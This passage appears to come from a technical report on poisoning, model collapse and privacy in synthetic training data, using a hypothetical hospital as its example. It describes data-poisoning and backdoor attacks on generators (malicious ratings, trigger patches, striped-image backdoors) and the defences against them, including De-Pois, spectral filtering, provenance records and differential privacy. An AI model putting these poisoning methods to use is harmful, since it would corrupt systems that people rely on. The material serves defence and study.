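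The harm malicious users do depends on how consistently they choose faulty data, as well as on how many of them there are. Suppose half of the generated patients are sound and half are faulty, and honest doctors favour sound ones by two to one. Without an attack, nearly all the patients are eventually sound. If a share $\varphi$ = 20% of raters always pick a faulty patient, the share of sound ones settles at $1 - 2\varphi$, or 60%. If the same 20% only favour faulty patients by two to one, they slow the improvement but don't stop it.

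Wei and Zhang trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and assumed that users preferred classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first and trucks last. The attacker could reverse 20% of a set of honest choices between pairs of images. With no reversals, airplanes became steadily more common. Reversing pairs at random had erratic effects, but the generator still produced a reasonable share of airplanes and cars. Reversing the most damaging pairs led it to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks. Image quality didn't get noticeably worse, so inspecting the images one at a time wouldn't reveal the attack.

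One attacked round had a modest effect, and the larger shift built up over repeated rounds. The average reward after one round was 6.36 with honest choices and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the targeted attacks. A generator that produced all ten classes equally often would score 5.5, so one attacked round mostly cancelled the gain from honest choices.

The researchers trained a scoring model on the altered pairs and let it select all 25,000 images for the next round, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when 20% of users are malicious. If the other 80% had chosen images themselves from long lists, following the assumed preferences, airplanes would have filled at least half of the selection after one round. The result is therefore a warning about systems that turn ratings into an automatic score, where a minority of bad ratings can affect every selection.

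Wei and Zhang conclude that mixing in real data doesn't defend against the attack, because it pulls the generator towards the real distribution rather than towards users' preferences. This is a failure for a company that wants to please its users, but a benefit for a hospital that wants its synthetic patients to resemble its real ones.

Ratings can also change as people get used to what a generator produces. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards the generator's latest output. Without real data, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats shifted the output towards cats. An attacker might therefore need to influence only the early ratings, though the researchers didn't test an attack.

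When 90% of each training batch was real data, the classes stayed nearly equal whichever preference came first. A theorem guarantees a single outcome if the synthetic share is small enough, but with the experiment's settings that share must be less than about one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues describe the theorem's constants as worst-case, so the experiment is better evidence here.

Choosing the real data carefully reduced the amount needed. The researchers wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. Real data weighted towards those classes achieved this when it made up a third of each batch, while real data spread evenly over all ten classes failed even at half. A hospital could do the same by adding extra real cases of its rare conditions.

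These rating experiments used flow and diffusion models, but the formulas apply to any generator, including a GAN, that accurately learns the selected samples. A GAN prone to mode collapse would probably lose the less popular kinds of sample even sooner.

### How realistic the attacks are

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Share tested | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pGAN | Labelled records | Up to 4% of records with ten classes, 40% with two | The victim's data and model, or a similar model |
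| VagueGAN | Updates to a shared classifier | 5% to 30% of participants | Its own data |
| Patched medical images | Updates to a shared generator | One participant in four | Its own data |
| Malicious ratings | Choices between samples | 20% of preference pairs | Honest users' tastes and recent samples |

Muñoz-González and colleagues say that an attacker would rarely know everything about the victim's system, and that they assumed full knowledge to study the worst case. An attacker can use a similar classifier in place of the victim's, though the attack would probably be less effective. In federated learning, the attacker doesn't need a substitute, because the server sends every participant the current model.

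The larger shares of malicious participants are implausible in a project run among hospitals. If the project had 20 members, a 30% share would require six hospitals to work together. One compromised hospital would be 5%, and at that level VagueGAN lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, though by 4.2 on CIFAR-100. An open project that anyone can join from a phone is more exposed if one person can cheaply register thousands of devices.

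One member in four could plausibly supply poisoned images, even without malice. Jin and Li point out that many medical images naturally contain marks resembling their patch. If one hospital's scanner stamped a logo on every image, it could accidentally spoil the shared generator. The damage would be obvious to anyone who looked at the generator's output.

Malicious ratings require the least access, since anyone with an account on a public platform can vote. But controlling 20% of the preference pairs on a popular service would take many votes, and Wei and Zhang assume that the attacker knows how many of them will count. A small service that retrains on a few thousand ratings would be a much easier target. The hospital can avoid most of this risk by accepting ratings only from its own doctors, but it would still need real examples of unusual patients to offset the doctors' preference for textbook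 cases.

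## Checking generated data before training on it

A hospital that doesn't trust its generator or its outside contributors can still check the data before retraining. The problems it finds depend mostly on what it can compare the data with.

### With nothing to compare against

The simplest check is an outlier test, which computes the average record of each class and discards the records furthest from it. This catches crude poison but can discard a larger share of the genuine records than of the poison, as happened with pGAN's realistic digits. TRIM, a related method for models that predict a number, fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model on those, and repeats. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, point out that TRIM's user must know in advance what share of the data is poisoned, and the attacker chooses that share.

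Activation clustering and spectral signatures are methods for detecting poisoned records from a classifier's activations. Both start by training a classifier on the suspect dataset and recording a late layer's activations for every record with a given label. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some scans of healthy lungs and labels them "pneumonia". The classifier learns to recognise genuine pneumonia from the lungs and the poisoned scans from the trigger, so the activations for "pneumonia" tend to form two groups.

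Activation clustering divides each class into two clusters and treats the class as suspicious if one is much smaller than the other. The spectral method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, scores each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and discards the highest scorers. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poison and the averages of the two groups are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the variance along the line between them is

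$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within each group. Let $\sigma^2$ be 1 and $\Delta$ be 5, and suppose genuine cases have a variance of 2 in the direction in which they differ most. With 10% poison, the formula gives 3.25, so the spectral method picks the right direction. With 1% poison it gives 1.25, and the method discards unusual genuine cases instead.

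Generated data can also hide larger amounts of poison. If half the class's records are generated, and the generator's artefacts shift their activations by 4 in some other direction, the variance in that direction is $1 + 0.25 \times 16 = 5$. The method then separates real records from generated ones and misses even the 10% poison. Zverev and colleagues found such shifts when they compared real and replayed images.

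An attacker can exploit the fact that real and generated pictures normally differ. Within one class in the *Data-Chain Backdoor* experiment, only the generated pictures carried faint stripes. A developer who found two clusters of equal size in that class would probably attribute them to the normal difference between real and generated pictures.

### With a small trusted set

If doctors check 1,000 real records by hand, the hospital can train its warning system with and without each new batch of synthetic patient records, and reject any batch that lowers accuracy on the checked records. This test measures harm directly, so the hospital doesn't need to know how to recognize poisoned data.

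The test misses attacks that barely affect accuracy. At 95% accuracy, a score based on 1,000 records has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Scoring both versions on the same records reduces this noise, but the dog-and-fish attack barely lowered accuracy, and the striped pictures slightly raised it. Smaller batches would narrow down where the poison is, but each has less effect on accuracy and needs its own training run, so testing 50,000 synthetic patients in batches of 500 takes 100 runs.

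De-Pois instead uses the trusted records to build a reference model that scores every suspect record. It relies on GANs for this:

1. A conditional GAN learns from the trusted records and generates more, until the enlarged set is as big as the suspect dataset. An extra classifier, the "authenticator", measures how well the generated records fit their labels, and its loss feeds into the GAN's training. On CIFAR-10, this gave an FID of 15.2, compared with 51.03 for an ordinary conditional GAN.
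2. A second conditional GAN, a Wasserstein GAN, trains on the enlarged set. De-Pois keeps its discriminator as the reference model, which tends to give clean records higher scores than poisoned ones.
3. The reference model scores the enlarged set. If the scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, De-Pois discards every suspect record that scores below $\mu - 1.96\sigma$.

On CIFAR-10, the mean score was −0.573 and the standard deviation was 0.211, so the cut-off was about −0.986. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2.5% of clean records fall below the cut-off, or 1,250 out of 50,000.

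The table shows how often De-Pois correctly classified records as clean or poisoned, for three sizes of trusted set. There was one poisoned record for every five clean ones. Fourclass is a small dataset of points in two classes.

| Attack | Dataset | 5% trusted | 20% trusted | 30% trusted | Best rival, 20% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted clean-label | CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 86.9% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
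| pGAN | CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 78.3% | 82.8% | 63.6% |
| Flipped labels | Fourclass | 88.9% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 84.0% |
| Attack on a price model | House prices | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 88.6% |

Deep-kNN, the rival in the first row, discards a record if most of its nearest neighbours in the classifier's representation have a different label. It worked better than De-Pois against the clean-label attack it was designed for. But De-Pois works to some degree against all four attacks, which matters because a defender rarely knows which one to expect. Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy above 90%, but the figures in the table average 85% with a 20% trusted set and 88% with a 30% one.

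Accuracy can also overstate how well a filter works when most records are clean. With five clean records for every poisoned one, a filter that discarded nothing would be 83% accurate. On house prices, De-Pois had 83.8% accuracy and 98% recall. If that recall refers to clean records, as the paper's other scores suggest, De-Pois caught only about an eighth of the poison. The same calculation implies that it caught about half of the clean-label poison and four fifths of the flipped labels. The pGAN scores don't fit the five-to-one ratio, so this calculation can't be used for them.

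De-Pois needs a fairly large trusted set. When the set shrank from 5% of the data to 0.5%, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 70%. Poisoned records in the trusted set lowered accuracy by about 10%, and by much more when they made up over a fifth of the set. Accuracy also fell when the trusted set lacked some classes. At the hospital, a reference model trained without examples of a condition could reject genuine records from patients who have it.

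Building the reference for CIFAR-10 would take about 30 hours on the team's modest graphics card if training time grows in proportion to the data. Once it is built, checking 1,000 images takes a tenth of a second. None of the reported attacks used a backdoor trigger. The tests also did not include ordinary GAN samples offered as training data, which might score lower because of their artefacts even when the samples are harmless.

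### Checking how features go together

A filter that checks records one at a time can't detect associative poisoning, which changes only how often two features occur together. To detect it, the hospital would have to compare the relationships between features in the suspect table with those in trusted records. A table with 40 features has $40 \times 39 / 2 = 780$ pairs of features and 9,880 triples.

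A computer can test all of these quickly, but so many tests produce false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about 39 pairs and 494 triples would look suspicious by chance. The hospital can limit the chance of any false alarm among the pairs to 5% by flagging only differences of at least about four standard errors, instead of the usual two. A correlation measured on $n$ trusted records has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the hospital needs at least 400 records to detect a planted shift of 0.2. For triples, the threshold rises to about 4.6 standard errors and the minimum to about 520 records, or far more if the combinations are rare.

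The generator's own errors are harder to deal with. Even the clean GAN in Mohus and colleagues' experiment shifted a genuine correlation by about 0.115. With 2,000 trusted records, that shift is about five standard errors, so the test would raise a false alarm, and more trusted records would only make the false alarm more certain. The hospital would need several clean generators to learn how much correlations normally change, and an attacker could still hide a shift within that range.

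### Where the data came from

A developer can also check who or what produced the data. Some generators add a watermark, a hidden pattern, to everything they make. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* cites proposals to use these watermarks to remove synthetic data from training sets. Such filtering could reduce accidental contamination if the companies that run generators cooperate, but an attacker can use a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

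*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping signed records of where data came from. Each dataset gets a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anybody alters them. Whoever revises the data signs the new version. A database stores the history and lets users add entries but not change old ones. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate and stops if the check fails.

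Hashes protect against a cheap attack on image collections that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who buys those domains can replace the pictures. The NSA and its partners estimate that effective poisoning costs roughly \$1,000 for many collections and as little as \$60 for some. If the compiler recorded a hash of each original picture, a user who downloads a replacement can detect the change.

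The hospital could record which version of the generator produced each synthetic dataset, along with a hash of the source data, the requested labels and the random seed. If somebody later discovered a backdoor in the generator, the hospital would know which models to withdraw.

Without such records, a developer has to infer the origin from the data. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, do this for text. They measure how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases tail off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They combine the three measurements, $f$, into one score:

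$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of the same measurements in text known to be written by humans. A high score means the text differs from the human average by more than human writing normally does.

Clinical notes and legal contracts are naturally repetitive, so they can look synthetic. When Myakala and colleagues set the cut-off using the same 15 documents that supplied $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the detector flagged 21.1% of clean clinical text instead of the intended 5%. Setting the cut-off with 100 separate documents lowered the figure to 4.4%, but the clinical text came from templates, so real notes might give different results. The combined score was slightly worse than vocabulary alone at ranking collections by their synthetic share, probably because much of the synthetic text was crude and repetitive. The method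 also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it.

*Detection and Attribution of Models Trained on Generated Data* (2024) describes a method that examines the finished model instead, first detecting whether it was trained on real data or a GAN's output, then identifying which GAN. The researchers tested the method on three datasets with four GAN designs and four downstream model designs, and found that models trained on data from different sources had different decision boundaries. A hospital that buys a finished warning system could use such a method to check whether the supplier used a GAN known to be compromised.

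Knowing where data came from doesn't show that they are harmless. A valid signature on a partner's file proves that the partner sent it, but a dishonest employee can sign poisoned records, and an honest one can sign records that somebody poisoned earlier. The NSA and its partners similarly note that content credentials, which are signed information attached to a picture or video, can't by themselves show that the content is true. Even a perfect detector of synthetic data wouldn't identify which data are poisoned, because synthetic data can be harmless and real data can be poisoned.

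### Verifying samples to prevent collapse

Filters can also remove a generator's honest errors. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider a generator that mislabels a share $p$ of its samples. A verifier, which could be a person or a program, keeps correct samples with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the samples it keeps if

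$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

For two classes and unlimited data, they prove that a simple classifier trained on these samples makes the best possible decisions if $p$ is below $p_\star$ and gets every decision backwards if $p$ is above it. With no filter, $p_\star$ is 1/2, which is where flipped labels ruined the classifiers in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Even a mediocre verifier, which keeps 90% of correct samples and 30% of wrong ones, raises $p_\star$ to 0.75.

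This assumes that the verifier is equally good on all kinds of samples, but an attacker can choose where to put the errors. Suppose 60% of the labels for one small group of patients are wrong and the verifier can't recognise errors in that group. Most of the labels it keeps for that group will then be wrong, even if it does well on average.

Feng and colleagues tested verification on transformers, the type of network behind language models. In one test, they used 200,000 examples to train a transformer to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix, then trained a second transformer on answers the first had generated. Without verification, the second transformer performed worse than the first, even after training on 10 million generated examples. When a verifier that knew the right answers selected the examples, the second transformer's accuracy nearly doubled.

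The choice of verifier mattered in a second test, on news summaries written by the language model Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select among Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Selecting with Llama-2 itself worked better. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its most accurate model is the best at selecting synthetic patients. It could have doctors label a few hundred samples, then measure $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each candidate verifier.

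Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, built a filter from the first model in the loop, which was trained only on real images. They trained a small classifier on that model's internal features of real images. In each later round, the classifier scored every image in the accumulated pool by its confidence in the image's label, and the next model was trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring images. Images from later rounds tended to score lower, so the filter kept more real images than random selection did. On digits and faces, it gave a lower FID than other methods with training sets of the same size, and comparable precision and recall.

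A developer can also correct faulty samples instead of discarding them. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* describes a diffusion model of human movement whose output went through a physics simulator before the next round. The model avoided collapse even with as much synthetic data as real. The paper also extends Bertrand and colleagues' stability condition. With correction of strength $\gamma$, the limit of 1/2 on the right-hand side becomes

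$$\frac{1+\gamma}{2+\gamma}$$

which rises towards 1 as the correction approaches perfection.

How well a correction works depends on the knowledge it uses. Cai and colleagues also tested a version that mapped each generated image to the nearest cluster centre of the real images. This made the images more typical, which reduced diversity and worsened FID. A physics simulator, by contrast, can correct an unusual movement without making it more typical.

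### The rare cases that filters discard

Many of these filters keep the records that look most like a reference. This can remove poisoned records, which often look unusual, but it can also remove records of rare patients, and losing those records is a form of synthetic drift.

If the data follow a bell curve and a developer discards the 10% of samples furthest from the centre, the remaining samples have about 62% of the original variance. When each generator trains only on the filtered output of the previous one, less than 1% of the variance remains after ten rounds. Discarding only the most extreme 1% each round leaves 46%. Without a filter, even a loop with just 100 samples per round would keep about 90% on average.

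Keeping all the old data doesn't prevent the loss. Let $\kappa$ be the share of variance that one filtering leaves, so $\kappa = 0.62$ when the filter discards 10%. If the pool already holds $t$ equal batches and gains another, its variance becomes

$$v_t = \frac{t\,v_{t-1} + \kappa\,v_{t-1}}{t+1} = v_{t-1}\left(1 - \frac{1-\kappa}{t+1}\right)$$

and over many rounds it shrinks roughly in proportion to $t^{-(1-\kappa)}$. About 45% is left after ten rounds and 20% after 100. Without a filter, as Turgeman and Tirer showed, a loop that keeps everything loses almost none of its expected variance.

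In that calculation, the filter's reference is perfectly centred. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* proves a similar result for a filter that favours samples near any fixed target, provided the loop starts close enough to it. The variance falls to zero and the average moves to the target. A children's hospital that selected the patients most like its own would therefore gradually remove adults from the data.

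The same paper tests this with diffusion models. Ten parties each held a skewed part of the real data, and in each round the selection method kept a quarter of the generated images. K-means keeps images near the centres of clusters in the generated pool, CenterMatch keeps those nearest the average of the real images, and CovMatch tries to keep a set whose features vary together as they do in the real images. The table gives the results after ten rounds.

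| Selection method | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 recall | Faces FID | Faces recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| K-means | 102 | 0.40 | 87 | 0.48 |
| CenterMatch | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| CovMatch | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Shared reference, best version | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, all three standard filters preserved less diversity than random selection, though CovMatch was only slightly worse. On faces, all three preserved more. The researchers suggest that faces share so much structure that even skewed reference data is useful. The filters also helped on CIFAR-10 when each party's data represented all the classes, so the narrow reference data caused the earlier loss of diversity.

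The last row shows the researchers' remedy, which lets the parties build a joint reference dataset without exchanging raw records. In one version, a server sends out a provisional reference, each party moves it partway towards its own data, and the server averages the results. Repeating this produces a dataset that lies between all of theirs. The researchers warn that a malicious or biased majority could still distort it.

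A small bias can do more harm than random error because it shifts the estimate in the same direction every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* compares two ways of repeatedly estimating the average of a bell curve with a variance of 1. One uses 100 samples and has no bias, while the other uses 200 samples but adds a bias of $1/\sqrt{200}$. Both have an expected squared error of 0.01 after one round. After ten rounds, the expected squared error is 0.1 for the unbiased method and 0.55 for the biased one.

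Filtering can also discard too much in a single round. Myakala and colleagues mixed statements of eight invented facts into a small collection of mostly synthetic text, then removed the highest-scoring parts first. Removing three quarters of the collection eliminated nearly all the synthetic text, but also two or three of the eight facts. A developer who doesn't know how much of the collection is synthetic can't tell when to stop filtering.

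The hospital can limit the damage by setting a separate cut-off for each condition and having a doctor review flagged records instead of deleting them. At De-Pois's cut-off, about 1,250 of 50,000 clean synthetic records would need review, which would take a doctor about 21 hours at one minute each. These steps would keep many rare cases in the data, but Xiang and colleagues' test suggests that people would miss subtle triggers. Poison like that in Draganov and colleagues' attack on language models may also get past automated checks.

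### What official guidance asks for

The NSA and its partners want developers to clean their data and remove statistical outliers before every training run, including later fine-tuning. They advise anyone who uses outside data or models to consider requiring a formal certificate that these are free of known compromised data. They acknowledge that filtering has limits, calling it "a best-effort endeavor" for very large models. NIST's AI 100-2 (2025) provides a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations.

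The agencies suggest adding artificial variations of existing samples to outnumber a small number of poisoned ones. This works if the variations come from clean records, but a GAN trained on the poisoned files may reproduce the poisoned samples in the same proportion.

Their rule for telling drift from poisoning is also unreliable here. It treats gradual changes as probable drift and abrupt ones as a probable attack, but malicious ratings can shift a generator gradually over many rounds, and a new virus can change a hospital's mix of patients within weeks. Newly checked records from the ward are better evidence than the speed of the change, because they show whether the patients themselves have changed. If only the training data look different, the hospital should suspect the generator or an attacker.

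## Limiting the influence of any single record

A filter stops only the poisoned records it detects. Another kind of defence limits how much any one record, good or bad, can change the trained model. This also protects privacy, because a record with little effect on a generator leaves little trace in its output.

Let $P$ be the distribution of training outputs when one patient's record is included, $Q$ the distribution when it isn't, and $d$ the total variation distance between them. If the patient is equally likely to have been included or not, an outsider who sees the output can guess which is true with at most $(1+d)/2$ probability of being right. An attacker who controls the record can raise the probability of any particular outcome, such as a generator that mislabels a rare condition, by at most $d$. If $d$ is 0.9, the outsider could be right 95% of the time, and the record makes some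 outcome 90 percentage points more likely. That outcome may be harmless, so a record that is easy to detect isn't necessarily dangerous. But if $d$ is small for every record, the output reveals little about whether any one patient was included, and an attacker who controls one record can do little damage.

### Detecting who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurer that obtains a hospital's public synthetic cancer data and tests whether an applicant was among the real patients behind it. If so, the insurer has learned the applicant's diagnosis.

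In a GAN, the discriminator is the easiest part to attack because it trains directly on the real records and tends to score them higher than records it wasn't trained on. In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) trained DCGAN on a random tenth of CIFAR-10, scored the whole dataset with its discriminator, and guessed that the highest-scoring tenth were the training images. After 400 passes through the training data, every guess was right, compared with 10% by chance. Against BEGAN, another GAN design, only 19% of guesses were right.

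Developers usually discard the discriminator after training, so Hayes and colleagues also tried an attack that needs only generated samples. They trained their own GAN on the samples and used its discriminator instead. The attack's guesses were correct 37% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 40% on faces. Measuring how close each real image was to the samples did no better than chance.

Distance works better if the attacker corrects for how easy each record is to imitate. In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019) measured the distance from a record to the closest generated sample, then compared it with the distance to the closest sample from a reference generator trained on other data. They scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was above 0.95 for generators trained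 on up to 512 photographs of celebrities, but fell as the training set grew. When the attacker had the generator's weights, the attack still worked for training sets of 20,000 faces, but for intensive-care records it was effective only up to about 8,000. *GAN-Leaks* warns that a generator trained on fewer than 10,000 records will probably reveal which records it was trained on. The imaginary hospital's dataset is close to that size.

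These are averages over many records, and Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) found in *Synthetic Data* that averages hide the people most at risk. They attacked one record at a time, training generators on datasets with and without it, then training a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart. Their targets in a set of Texas hospital records were five random patients and five outliers, such as patients with unusually high bills. The random patients were almost perfectly protected, but for one outlier, the attacker identified membership from CTGAN's output more than 99% of the time. In the hospital, the most exposed patients would therefore be the unusual ones, whose records are also the hardest for the generator to reproduce well.

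Recent work has made such tests broader and easier to run. Ward and colleagues ran a range of attacks on nine generators and 48 tables, and kept the best result for each. CTGAN's average AUC was 0.544, and the best attack identified 2.8% of its training records with no false alarms. Some of that 2.8% is probably luck, because a table of 1,000 rows left only 100 non-members for the test, and the best of a dozen independent attacks that guessed at random would score about 3%. Other findings are more robust. Generators that made better data leaked more, and so did those trained on smaller tables. The industry's usual check, which tests whether synthetic rows lie closer to training rows than to other real rows, correlated only weakly with attack success (0.225).

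An auditor can't rely on a single attack. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward and Wang, 2025) found that no attack was best in every case and that combining several was safer than choosing one. Vulnerability also depends on the generator's design. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) found GANs less vulnerable than variational autoencoders. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) found Bayesian networks, a statistical method, more vulnerable than CTGAN and other neural generators on most datasets.

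The strongest attacks require a lot of computation because they train hundreds of generators. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) proposes a test that trains only two, on training sets that partly overlap. A classifier learns to tell the two generators' synthetic data apart, and the tester then checks whether it can also tell which training set each unshared real record came from. If it can, the generator is leaking. The paper reports that this test is about as sensitive as the attacks that train hundreds of generators. It also reports that synthetic data can offer a better balance of privacy and realism than adding noise to real records, while Stadler and colleagues found no advantage over traditional anonymisation, which groups values and deletes unusual rows. Both findings could be right, since they compare synthetic data with different alternatives. Scassola and colleagues work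 for Aindo, a synthetic-data company, and tested its generator among others.

### Training a GAN under differential privacy

Passing these tests doesn't protect a generator from a better attack next year. Differential privacy does, because it limits the effect of a record on every possible output. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

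$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one record can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely, and at $\varepsilon = 1$, at most 2.72 times. The extra term $\delta$ is an allowance for failure, often 1 in 100,000. If $S$ is the set of outputs for which a membership attack returns "yes", the definition limits the attack's detection rate to at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its false-alarm rate, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack with a 10% false-alarm rate can therefore detect at most about 27% of members.

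In a GAN, only the discriminator needs protection, because the generator never receives the real records. Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, built a private version of CTGAN. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks real rows at random, and the generator makes a synthetic row to match one value in each.
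2. For each pair of rows, the program computes a gradient $g_i$, the change to the discriminator's weights that this pair calls for. If the gradient is longer than a limit $C$, the program shrinks it to length $C$.
3. The program adds up the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to $C$:

$$\tilde g = \sum_i g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

4. The discriminator learns from $\tilde g$, and the generator then learns from the discriminator's scores.

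One row can change the sum by only a limited amount, and the noise hides that change. Under a rule called post-processing, the privacy guarantee also applies to the generator and anything computed from its samples.

Zuo and colleagues also had to close other leaks in ordinary CTGAN. CTGAN fits bell curves to the real data, so they replaced these with equal-width bins over a publicly known range. CTGAN also samples rare values more often, which complicates the privacy calculation, so the private version selects rows at random. This removes one of CTGAN's main ways of learning rare categories.

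Small oversights can break the privacy guarantee. Stadler and colleagues tested two published programs at $\varepsilon = 0.1$: PATE-GAN, which divides the real records among several discriminators and adds noise to their votes, and PrivBayes, a private Bayesian network. In theory, an attacker's detection rate could exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 10.5 percentage points. For two of the five hospital outliers, the gap was more than 90 points. Both programs read the range of each column from the real data, so a patient with a bill higher than all the others visibly widened the range of the synthetic bills. Taking the ranges from a source other than the real data fixed most of the problem.

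Ward and colleagues later tested another version of PATE-GAN at $\varepsilon = 1$. On the ten tables where attacks worked best, they identified an average of 19% of members with no false alarms, and concluded that even conservative settings can leak. If the true false-alarm rate were zero, a sound guarantee would rule out this result, so the program may have a fault. The test sets may also have been too small to reveal some false alarms. At a measured false-alarm rate of 10%, the attacks detected 29.8% of members, only slightly above the theoretical limit of 27%. Selecting the best attacks and the most vulnerable tables could explain that difference.

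### The same guarantee against poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the privacy guarantee into a limit on poisoning. Suppose an attacker changes $k$ records. Going from the clean dataset $D_0$ to the poisoned one $D_k$ takes $k$ steps, each of which changes one record. With $\delta = 0$, each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so

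$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_{k-1}) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0) \in S]$$

Now let $M$ be the hospital's generator, and suppose the warning system trains only on the generator's samples. By post-processing, the same limit applies to the warning system. Poisoning can only cause faults, such as missing a rare illness, that could also arise by chance from clean data, and $k$ poisoned records can multiply the probability of such a fault by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

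With three poisoned records, the factor is $e^3 \approx 20$ at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the fault has a 1% chance of arising from clean data, poisoning can raise that to at most 20% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. To raise it to 50%, the attacker needs at least four records at $\varepsilon = 1$, or 40 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Neither setting would stop the attacker who planted 100 false cases of a rare condition, since even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$.

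When $\delta$ isn't zero, the poisoned probability can be higher by up to

$$\delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

For three records at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this is about 0.0001, which hardly matters. The definition of one change matters more. Ma and colleagues count altering a record as one change, while Zuo and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ for adding or removing a record, so altering one counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Under their definition, three altered records at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a factor of $e^6$, or about 400.

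Ma and colleagues tested attacks on simple private learners rather than generators. The attacks succeeded when the attacker could alter enough records, but they did less damage than the theoretical limit allows. That limit describes the worst case, so a generator with a weak guarantee may still resist many real attacks.

The hospital can weaken the protection by mixing real records with the synthetic ones, because a poisoned record can then reach the warning system without passing through the private generator. Reusing the same records to train new generators also weakens it. Keeping the original records is the best defence against model collapse, but training a new generator on them every year for ten years at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives a combined $\varepsilon$ of 1 for any record used in all ten.

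### Why rare patients lose most

Differential privacy limits the influence of three genuine patients with a rare disease just as it limits three poisoned records. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, those patients' records can make the generator at most 1.35 times as likely to learn to produce their disease as it would be without them, so it will almost certainly fail to learn the disease from them. It can still learn a common illness because thousands of patients' records push the discriminator in the same direction and together outweigh the noise.

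Zuo and colleagues measured this effect on financial tables with rare classes. One table covered 10,000 bank customers, a fifth of whom had left the bank. Classifiers were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on customers who left and the accuracy on customers who stayed. Training on ordinary CTGAN's output gave 0.670, while training on the private version's output at $\varepsilon = 1$ gave 0.523, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The private data were almost useless for predicting who would leave, even though the customers who left were not a tiny group.

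Noise causes only part of the damage. On a table of census records, Zuo and colleagues scored how closely each synthetic column matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. Ordinary CTGAN scored 0.855 and the private version 0.710 at $\varepsilon = 1$. With the noise switched off, the private version scored only 0.759, so about two thirds of the loss came from the other changes to CTGAN. Loosening the privacy guarantee to $\varepsilon = 10$ raised the score only to 0.716.

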